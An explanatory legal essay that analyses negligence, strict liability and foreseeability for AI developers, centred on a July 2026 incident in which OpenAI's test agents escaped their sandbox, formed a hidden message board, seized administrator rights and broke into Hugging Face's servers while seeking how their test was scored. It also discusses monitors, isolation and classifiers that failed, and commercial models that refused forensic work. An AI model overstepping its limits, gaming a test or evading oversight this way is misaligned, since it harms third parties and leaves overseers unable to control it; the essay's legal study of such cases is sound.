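# Negligence liability for AI developers when autonomous agents cause harm, compared with the duties of nuclear engineers

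## Negligence, strict liability, criminal liability and safety cases

Under negligence law, people who fail to take reasonable care must compensate those they injure as a result. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless driving, medical malpractice and defamation. In the United States, state judges made most tort law case by case, and legislatures have since added to it. Tort law covers new activities by default, so courts could hear claims about cars without a new statute, and they can do the same for artificial intelligence.

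AI companies now build software agents that work for hours without supervision, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Lawyers disagree about whether developers should pay for such harm under negligence law. Nuclear engineers offer a comparison because they have worked for decades under legal duties that lawmakers wrote with rare and very large accidents in mind.

### Autonomous agents

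An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A user might tell it to repair a faulty program or buy supplies for a party. The agent then searches the web, writes and runs code or fills in order forms until it reports that it has finished. Its core is a model, a very large mathematical function that turns inputs such as text into outputs. The developer is the company that trains the model.

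The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains why a company may not know in advance what its AI agent will do. Engineers choose the model's general structure, but not its weights, the numbers inside it. A learning algorithm starts with more or less random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the algorithm strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right ones. No one writes down the steps the model should follow. Additional software then lets the model use a web browser or a computer's command line.

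A developer can know well what it trained an agent to achieve but little about how the agent will do it. Reading the weights helps little because they are a vast array of numbers with no legible instructions. Testing helps more, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for any set of tests to cover, and some of its abilities are discovered only after release. Ramakrishnan's mildest example is Operator, an OpenAI agent that charged $31 worth of eggs to its user's credit card, although nothing in its instructions called for the purchase. A company that gives an agent the means to pay can expect it to buy the wrong thing occasionally, even if the company could not have predicted that particular purchase.

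### The four elements of negligence

To win a negligence case, the injured person (the claimant, or in American courts the plaintiff) must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Under the ordinary civil standard of proof, each must be more likely true than not. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, uses the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road. Suppose she hits a cyclist and breaks his leg.

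The driver owes a duty of care to other people on the road, including the cyclist. The legal scholar Bryan Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that modern courts define this duty very broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that defendants usually do not contest it.

A defendant breaches the duty if she takes less precaution than the court requires, a level called the standard of care. The usual standard is what a reasonably prudent person would have done, regardless of the defendant's own abilities. In Choi's example, a professional racing driver and a teenager with a new licence must meet the same standard. For doctors and lawyers, courts normally look instead to the customs of the profession.

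Causation has two requirements. First, the breach must have caused the injury in fact, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. If the cyclist swerved out so late that an attentive driver would have hit him too, the phone made no difference and his claim fails. Second, the breach must be a proximate cause, meaning that its link to the injury is not too remote. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the driver's place would have foreseen harm of this general kind. A broken leg is clearly foreseeable. If a fire then breaks out at the hospital and burns the cyclist, few courts would make the driver pay for the burns, even though he would not have been there but for her breach.

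The last element of negligence is damage. The cyclist has a broken leg and a wrecked bicycle, so he can sue. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but she has not committed the tort of negligence, however badly she drove.

When an AI agent causes harm, the same four elements apply to its developers. Jurors would ask how carefully the company designed, tested, deployed and maintained the system. Ramakrishnan argues that they would not have to understand the model's weights, just as jurors in a road accident case don't have to understand the neuroscience of the driver's brain.

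Causation is harder to prove. Suppose a company skips a round of safety testing and its agent later injures someone. The victim must prove that the company should have run the tests, that the agent caused the injury, and that testing would have prevented it by exposing the fault and leading the company to repair the agent or hold it back. The last point can be difficult to establish when the system is opaque. Ramakrishnan responds that courts often relax the proof of causation once the carelessness is plain. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain type of accident, and an accident of that type follows, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Not every court goes that far, so a claimant against an AI developer could not rely on this inference.

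### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted her mooring lines, which then gave way, and she drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak. The barge's owner wanted the tug companies to pay, but they would owe less if the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

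Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless when

B < P × L,

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the loss it would avert, discounted by the chance of that loss.

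Some invented figures show how this would work for an AI company. Isolating a test computer from the internet costs $50,000. Without isolation, an agent has a one in a hundred chance of getting out and doing $20 million of damage. P × L is then $200,000, four times the cost of the precaution, so a company that omits it is careless. If the chance is one in a thousand, P × L falls to $20,000 and the omission is reasonable. The result depends on P, which is the number the developer knows least about when the agent is of a new kind.

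Courts treat the formula as a guide. Hand introduced the algebra with the words "Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief", assigned no values to its three variables, and said that no general rule could settle when an attendant's absence makes an owner liable. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. He left open whether custom should decide the matter at night. Jurors may never hear of the formula. California's standard negligence instruction, quoted by Ramakrishnan, doesn't include it, and jurors are instead instructed to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

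### Strict liability, products liability and employers

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives two examples: a dynamite blast whose rubble strikes a passer-by, and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner are strictly liable because blasting and keeping tigers are "abnormally dangerous" activities.

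Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, list what courts weigh when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability: how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much the activity benefits society, and how common it is in the community. They think that building the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but note that courts are reluctant to add new activities to this class.

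Products liability makes the makers and sellers of a product pay for harm that a defect in it causes. Lawyers often call it strict because, in its textbook form, the claimant need only show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused an injury, without showing that the seller was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it more accurately as a mixture, since some of its tests resemble negligence and the mixture varies from state to state. Products liability also requires a sale or other distribution. An agent that a company uses only inside its own business has reached no customer, and Ramakrishnan concludes that products liability does not cover the harm it does.

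An employer is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, but normally not for what they do outside it. If an employee carelessly crashes a company car while on company business, both he and the employer are liable. This rule is one reason why claimants usually sue the company rather than the engineer over careless engineering. Some scholars would extend it by analogy, making a company liable for its AI agent as it would be for an employee. That would be new law, because an agent is not a legal person and courts have no settled way to find that the agent itself was negligent.

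### Financial loss and punitive damages

Under the economic loss rule, negligence law usually does not compensate financial loss unconnected to injury or property damage. The cyclist can recover the wages he misses while his leg heals, because they follow from a physical injury, but a café that loses a day's custom because the crash has closed the road generally recovers nothing. Choi explains that courts fear such losses spread without limit and are hard to measure, and that they often prefer to let people divide these risks by contract. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a leading New York case, a lender lost money by relying on a report that accountants had negligently prepared on a client's finances, but could not recover from them in negligence.

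This rule matters a lot for software agents, whose victims may lose money or data without any physical damage. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is told to keep a business profitable and defrauds a stranger. Under orthodox doctrine, the stranger has no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless in testing the agent. The law treats the case like that of a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and repeats market tips to someone who unwisely follows them. Ramakrishnan finds this indefensible and wants courts to recognise a duty to guard against agents doing what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The rule already has exceptions for professional malpractice and, as Choi reports, in some cases about stolen data.

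A successful claimant usually receives compensatory damages, which aim to restore what he lost. A driver who does $3,000 of damage pays $3,000. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter. American courts reserve these for outrageous conduct, which includes reckless indifference to the rights of others, and statutes or the Constitution may limit the amount. Ramakrishnan expects that a developer would invite a punitive award by arguing that it could not have made a dangerous model any safer, since it would be admitting that it knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

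### Criminal guilt and safety cases

Injured people bring civil claims, which end in a payment if they succeed. The state brings criminal cases, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the civil test of "more likely than not". Most serious offences also require a guilty state of mind, which means that the defendant intended the harm, knew that it would follow, or was reckless, meaning aware of a serious risk and willing to take it anyway. For some offences it is enough to prove gross negligence, a failure of care so bad that it deserves punishment. Ordinary carelessness is enough for a civil claim but seldom for a serious criminal conviction in American or British law. A convicted defendant may be fined or imprisoned, and an engineer cannot transfer a prison sentence to an employer or insurer.

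One event can lead to both kinds of case. If the cyclist dies, his family may sue the driver while the state prosecutes her. An acquittal would not defeat the family's claim, because the family has less to prove.

Courts apply most of this law after something has gone wrong, whereas engineers in some hazardous industries must justify a system before they run it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The organisation that wants to operate the system is normally responsible for making the argument. In Britain's nuclear industry, it must show that it has reduced the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

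### Two questions

Ramakrishnan reads current American law as making ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. One question is whether negligence is the right rule for a company whose autonomous agent harms someone, or whether a stricter rule, or no liability, would serve people better. Another is whether a developer under a negligence rule would face anything like what a nuclear engineer faces. For the engineer, the rules on compensating victims, the duty to show in advance that a plant is safe and the threat of prosecution are separate matters, so a similarity in one would not establish a similarity in the others.

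## The breach of Hugging Face, examined as a negligence claim

Hugging Face runs an online platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took control of parts of its internal systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do so or knew that they had. Hugging Face is the obvious claimant in negligence, but the claim is hypothetical. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration.

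Most of the facts come from two reports of 26 August: OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They relied heavily on one of those models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards. METR's report is therefore a good source on what the agents did, but most of the evidence on how careful OpenAI was comes from OpenAI itself.

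### May to August 2026

The trouble began in training in May, when some agents received tasks they could not complete because they needed files from the internet and had no internet access. They could use a shared service for installing software packages, and on 12 May an agent used it to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents answered such notes, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service. At about that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed some instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

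On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package service while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The activity continued until it crashed the service on 4 July. Investigators then found that the agents had taken over the service. OpenAI shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and built a fresh copy. According to METR, OpenAI also paused some evaluations. OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

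Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents regained internet access, and later that day they set up a new message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, while some agents declined. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked the attacking agents out on 13 July.

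OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which lists five customer datasets among the things the agents accessed. All five were apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

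Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were breaking into its own research systems, and on 20 July staff linked those agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI took eight days from the first intrusion to notice anything wrong, and nine to discover that it was the source.

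The agents gained nothing from the attack. METR concluded that they were looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, although Hugging Face and OpenAI had at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

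### Duty

A company that runs agents skilled at breaking into computers creates a risk for anyone whose computers those agents can reach, so OpenAI would struggle to deny that it owed some duty of care.

This duty applies even though the main model was unreleased. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to put on the market, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has pointed out that policy overlooks models used inside the lab. Products liability has a similar gap, but under negligence law a company that keeps something dangerous on its own premises can be liable if it gets out.

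OpenAI could still argue that it had no duty to protect Hugging Face from purely financial loss. California courts treat this as a question of duty, but the answer depends on what kind of damage Hugging Face suffered.

### The missing precautions and their cost

Breach looks like the strongest part of the claim. Negligence law judges defendants by what they knew or should have known before the accident, and by 7 July OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, organise themselves on a message board and take over the package service. OpenAI would rely on the same test to argue that it was dealing with something new. It calls the episode an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It had built a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for the tests, and says the controls reflected its understanding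 of the threat at the time.

Of OpenAI's omissions, switching off its classifiers sounds the worst but is probably the easiest to defend. These programs detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work in OpenAI's public products. ExploitGym requires a model to do the work that classifiers block, so leaving them on would have ruined the test, and OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Similarly, a car maker may crash cars on purpose if it does so on a closed track. A jury would have to decide how well OpenAI had contained the test.

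Other safeguards would have interfered less with the test. In its public products, OpenAI gives the model standing instructions to stay within bounds and surrounds it with software that limits how it works. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the test with these safeguards and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Written instructions cost almost nothing to add. OpenAI could reply that a model instructed to be cautious may not show everything it can do, which the test was meant to measure.

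OpenAI has less excuse for the missing monitors. Its models write out their reasoning as text before they act, and OpenAI already had systems that checked this text for signs of misconduct. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post that accompanied the technical report, admits that these monitors covered many major training runs and most internal coding agents but not the tests in question. Monitoring would not have spoiled the measurement, because a monitor only reads the text. It would have required computing power and people to respond to alarms. OpenAI has not published what this would have cost, but METR's investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits to study their 1,300 transcripts. That figure is only a rough guide, because the investigators went over their material many times, while OpenAI would have had to scan the work of tens of thousands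 of agents once. A cost on that scale seems affordable for a company of OpenAI's size.

Better isolation would have slowed OpenAI's research. The package service was the weak point, because it could reach the internet and many separate jobs shared the same credentials for it. OpenAI could have run its cybersecurity tests without the service, for instance by installing the necessary software beforehand. That would have taken engineers more time, and some tests would have lacked a package that nobody had thought to include. OpenAI blocked the service on 20 July and then removed it from the research environment, saying its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". A claimant could make only limited use of these changes, because American courts generally do not accept repairs after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, since doing so would discourage repairs. Courts may admit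 the evidence if the defendant argues that the precaution was impossible.

The simplest precaution was to stop, which would have meant losing one test run on 27 June, or a delay of perhaps some weeks on 7 July while engineers looked for other ways out of the sandbox. OpenAI can fairly answer that it did not ignore the July crash. Within about two days it had closed the known hole, rebuilt the service and told the manufacturer, JFrog, about the flaw. But it then let the same kind of agent look for other ways out. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know how significant the message board was. One team had seen it in May, however, and responders had come across it again in June. The leaders' ignorance is a poor defence for a company, because the law generally attributes to an employer what its employees learn in the course of their work.

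OpenAI could also have removed the impossible tasks. ExploitGym had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dropping them would have taken little effort, but it would also have removed some problems that were very hard rather than impossible, which a test of maximum ability needs.

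Hand compared the burden of precautions with the loss that a careful company would have expected, which can be larger than the loss that occurred. The agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached a working system. Developers download public software from Hugging Face and run it on their own machines, so tampering with that software could have harmed people with no connection to either company. The burden of monitoring the tests or leaving them off for a few more weeks looks small compared with that potential harm.

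### Admissions and allegations

Nearly all of these facts are OpenAI's own admissions, which a claimant could put before a jury. The company accepts in its blog post that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In its technical report of the same day, it wrote that they "could have" done so. The difference matters legally because "could have" does not imply that anyone was careless in missing the signals. Both sentences about the signals also refer to the benefit of hindsight, so neither is an admission of negligence.

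California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, though not in negligence, and the claims in that suit remain unproven. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and failing to monitor its experiments adequately. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the state proves the higher number, OpenAI will find it harder to describe the July breach as an outlier. The number alone would not show how serious the other incidents were or what OpenAI did about them.

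### "Every major lab" and industry custom

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This claim has some support, as METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

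In a negligence case this would be an argument about custom. If a defendant took the precautions usual in its industry, a jury may treat that as evidence of reasonable care. The jury can infer that the precautions were practical and that people who know the business thought them sufficient. It can also see that a verdict against the defendant would condemn a whole industry's practice.

But industry custom does not settle whether a company was negligent. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Learned Hand's tugboat cases. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when they met a gale, and the barges sank. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers. Few tug companies supplied them at the time. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a cheap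 and useful device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Otherwise companies could lower the legal standard by all being equally careless.

OpenAI's argument is also weak because facing a common problem, as every tug company did with storms, does not show that a company took the common precautions. To rely on custom, OpenAI would have to show that other developers also ran dangerous cybersecurity tests without monitors, next to a shared service with internet access, and restarted them within days of a takeover. Pusateri's statement does not show this. Developers publish little about how they run internal tests, so either side would probably need other companies' documents or former employees to prove what was normal.

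The choice of industry matters too, because AI testing is young and has few settled habits, while computer security has many. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a comment from a security training organisation's threat-monitoring service, recommends isolating whatever executes code and giving each machine only the access it needs, and describes these lessons as "older than the headline". Hugging Face's lawyers would call security engineers as expert witnesses and ask them about shared credentials. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that those habits developed in response to human attackers, and that nobody had experience with hundreds of cooperating agents. OpenAI's own report does little to support that reply, since it describes the old fundamentals of access control and isolation as no less vital than before.

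Internally, OpenAI already used its monitors for most of its coding agents. A company's own rules do not set the legal standard, and it would be perverse to penalise a company for being careful elsewhere, but this practice shows that OpenAI had the tool and knew how to use it.

### Would the precautions have prevented the breach?

Hugging Face would have to connect each omission to its loss, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

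Hugging Face has a very good causation argument about OpenAI's decision to restart testing. The agents that carried out the attack came from test runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, and without those runs they would not have attacked anyone that week. OpenAI could argue that a reasonable pause would have ended before anyone found the remaining flaws in the package service, so the same breach would have happened a little later. Hugging Face would need to show that a proper review during the pause would have led OpenAI to close off the service or watch the tests more closely. A jury could easily believe that, given the two months of incidents involving that service.

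Causation is nearly as clear for the failure to isolate the agents. They reached the internet through the package service, and without it they would have needed another way out. The flaw they used was new to OpenAI, so patching known flaws more thoroughly would not have stopped them. The claimant would therefore have to argue that OpenAI should have removed the service from the tests entirely. The reasoning in *Zuchowicz* would help in courts that accept it, because an agent's escape is the accident that isolation is meant to prevent.

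OpenAI appears to concede the point on monitoring. It says in its technical report that the monitoring system it now uses would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of conduct, and a system tuned on a known attack will naturally detect that attack. Hugging Face would have to prove what the monitors of early July would have caught. The agents were quite open about their plans in their written reasoning, so an older monitor would probably have noticed something.

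Someone would then have had to respond to the page. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alert, identified the cause and let the test continue. OpenAI could hardly rely on this in its defence, since it would be arguing that a warning was useless because its own employees would have ignored it. Responders are now supposed to pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but that rule was introduced only after the breach.

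The effect of the standing instructions is harder to judge. A hundredfold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 agents, and a single agent found both the shared credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. But most agents joined the attack after meeting others that were already involved, so with fewer involved, the message board might never have grown. METR thinks classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this.

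Factual causation therefore looks fairly strong, and Hugging Face would need to succeed on only one of these omissions. Proximate cause depends on foreseeability, which is a separate dispute. However, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from using the AI's autonomy as a defence.

OpenAI could still try to reduce the award. California courts deduct a claimant's own share of the fault, and the agents got in through weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack moved through its systems over a weekend, and that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face should have had such alerts already. It could also blame the users who left their credentials in public, and JFrog, whose software contained the flaws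 that let the agents out. A jury might assign some fault to each of them. But OpenAI itself called the attack unprecedented, which would weaken its argument that Hugging Face should have withstood it, and most jurors would probably assign OpenAI the largest share.

### What Hugging Face lost

Damage is the weakest element of the claim, because no one was hurt and no machine broke. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised servers, replace the stolen credentials and many others as a precaution, and hire outside forensic specialists. Its staff worked around the clock. They also had to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, said was impractical by hand. The company used AI for much of this work. Commercial models refused to process the attack data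 because their safeguards misclassified the investigators as attackers, so the company ran an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Its disclosure does not give the total cost.

Under the economic loss rule, Hugging Face could recover these costs in negligence only if they followed from damage to its property or if an exception applied. California's highest court applied the rule strictly in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The court accepted that the losses were real but rejected the claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the company.

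Hugging Face's best argument is that the agents did damage its property. They ran their own programs on its servers and altered its systems so thoroughly that engineers had to rebuild them. If a vandal had put sand in the machines, the law would treat the repair bill as property damage and allow recovery of the reasonable cost of investigation as a consequence of that damage, like the cyclist's lost wages. It seems odd to deny recovery of the same costs because the damage was done with software.

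Courts disagree, however, about whether altered data counts as damaged property. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), also from California's highest court, concerned trespass rather than negligence, but it shows how the judges think about harm to computers. A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The court held that this was not trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails neither damaged them nor impaired their working, and the time staff lost dealing with the emails was not an injury to the machines. Hugging Face has a better case than Intel, since the agents took control of its servers and forced it to rebuild some of them. But the money it spent finding out what the agents had read looks more like Intel's lost time. OpenAI might also argue that the physical machines belonged to somebody else, since Hugging Face ran at least some of the affected systems on public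 cloud services.

Compensation for the exposed data would be harder still to win. A stolen credential has no value once its owner has replaced it. Copies of private code may be worth something to a competitor, but Hugging Face would have to show that it lost money because OpenAI's agents held them. The clearest harm may have fallen on the people who wrote the private tests, because agents copied parts of their data into public datasets and a test is worth less once its questions have leaked. Their loss is purely financial too. The exceptions for stolen data that Choi describes would probably help a customer suing the company that had promised to look after the data more than they would help Hugging Face or the test writers.

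The remaining exception is the special relationship, under which California courts sometimes allow a claim for financial loss when the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to affect the claimant, such as building work in the claimant's shop. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but its test had nothing to do with that contract, and it never intended to involve Hugging Face. A sympathetic court could extend the exception, since there was only one main victim and its repair costs are naturally limited, unlike the lost trade of a whole district. Under current law, Hugging Face would more likely recover the cost of rebuilding its servers than its other losses, if it recovered anything.

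The result would have been quite different if the agents had entered a hospital's network and shut down equipment a patient depended on. The evidence about monitors, isolation and the restart on 7 July would have been the same, but the economic loss rule would not have applied.

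## California's law against blaming the AI, and the question of foreseeability

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that a harm was not their doing because their AI agent acted on its own. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and in a negligence case that argument defeats the claim if it succeeds.

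### What the section bars and what it keeps

The section defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with more or less autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". This definition therefore covers an agent that damages only software or data. It does not require a high degree of autonomy, so a spam filter that has learned its own rules probably also qualifies.

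A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", whether or not the claim is for negligence. In one lawsuit, the rule could apply to the company that trained a model, another that adapted it and a hospital that ran it. In July 2026 OpenAI was both developer and user.

The bill's supporters were thinking mostly of chatbots. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. In *Request for Signature*, the Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), a co-sponsor, cited a Canadian attempt to blame AI for false promises to customers. It apparently meant Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own words,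 which a tribunal rejected in 2024. The Institute compared AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

The Institute did not expect the bill to create any new liability. It wrote that the makers and users of AI would be "equally responsible or not responsible" for harm as those of any other machine, and that even the bill's opponents agreed this should be the law. The barred argument was already weak, because an agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Claimants benefit mainly because they no longer have to spend time and money defeating it.

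The rest of the section preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". This wording is loose, because an affirmative defence is normally something the defendant must prove, such as that the claimant sued too late, whereas the claimant must prove causation and foreseeability. The legislature probably meant only that defendants may still contest them. Defendants may also offer evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so OpenAI could try to put some of the blame on JFrog or on Hugging Face itself. It presumably could not assign a share to the agents, since that would amount to the barred defence.

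The same evidence can support both the barred argument and the permitted one. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that lets an agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In California, the developer may not tell the jury that the agent alone caused the death. But the developer may call an engineer to testify that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. If the jurors believe the engineer, the family may still lose the case.

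### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In a negligence case, a judge may consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, and jurors consider it when deciding breach and proximate cause.

Judges have argued about the role of foreseeability in duty since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody would have expected the guard's act to endanger a person standing where she was. In dissent, Judge William Andrews argued that everyone owes a general duty of care, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause.

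American states still differ on how foreseeability affects duty. According to Abungu, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, and courts in Oregon effectively presume it. Iowa and Nebraska start from a presumption of duty that strong policy reasons can displace. New York's courts examine the facts of each case, which gives a defendant a chance to end the case before a jury hears it.

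When California judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, they consider foreseeability only in general terms. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, and a motorist veered off the road, hit the trailer and died. The California Supreme Court held that the judge should consider whether the general type of careless conduct at issue is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred. The jury decides whether the particular collision was foreseeable. In a claim by Hugging Face, the judge would consider whether careless testing of hacking agents tends to lead to break-ins.

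To decide breach, jurors consider how likely and how serious a reasonable person would have expected the harm to be (P and L in the Hand formula). They don't need to find that the defendant could have predicted the exact injury. In an example Abungu borrows from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, yet they are equally negligent because they exposed others to the same dangers.

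Proximate cause requires a closer look at what happened. A claim can fail on proximate cause if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange, or the defendant had no reason to think about the victim.

### How much detail a defendant must foresee

Whether an accident counts as foreseeable often depends on how the lawyers describe it. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. No driver would predict that sequence, but anyone can predict that a crash may send debris onto people nearby. The court held that the death was foreseeable. Claimants' lawyers prefer broad descriptions and defendants' lawyers prefer narrow ones, and no rule fixes the right level of detail.

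Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks lawyers exaggerate the problem AI poses for foreseeability. Negligence law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and he finds the category obvious for most AI systems. For example, an autonomous car may collide with something, and a program that reads medical scans may miss a tumour. He makes this point mainly about companies that deploy AI, but extends it to developers.

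But his examples are systems built for one task, and he accepts that more autonomous systems could make even the category of harm unpredictable. This exception matters more now that agents can use a browser and a command line for almost anything. A claimant could argue that the developer of such an agent should expect every sort of computer misuse, but a category that wide would make nearly all harm foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer protect anyone from liability for freak accidents. Herbosch's test works well only if the court chooses a category narrow enough for a careful developer to know what to guard against.

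### Abungu's argument from abstraction choices

Several legal scholars argue that a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to predict a system's behaviour if the people who built it cannot. Abungu responds that the builders are responsible for that unpredictability.

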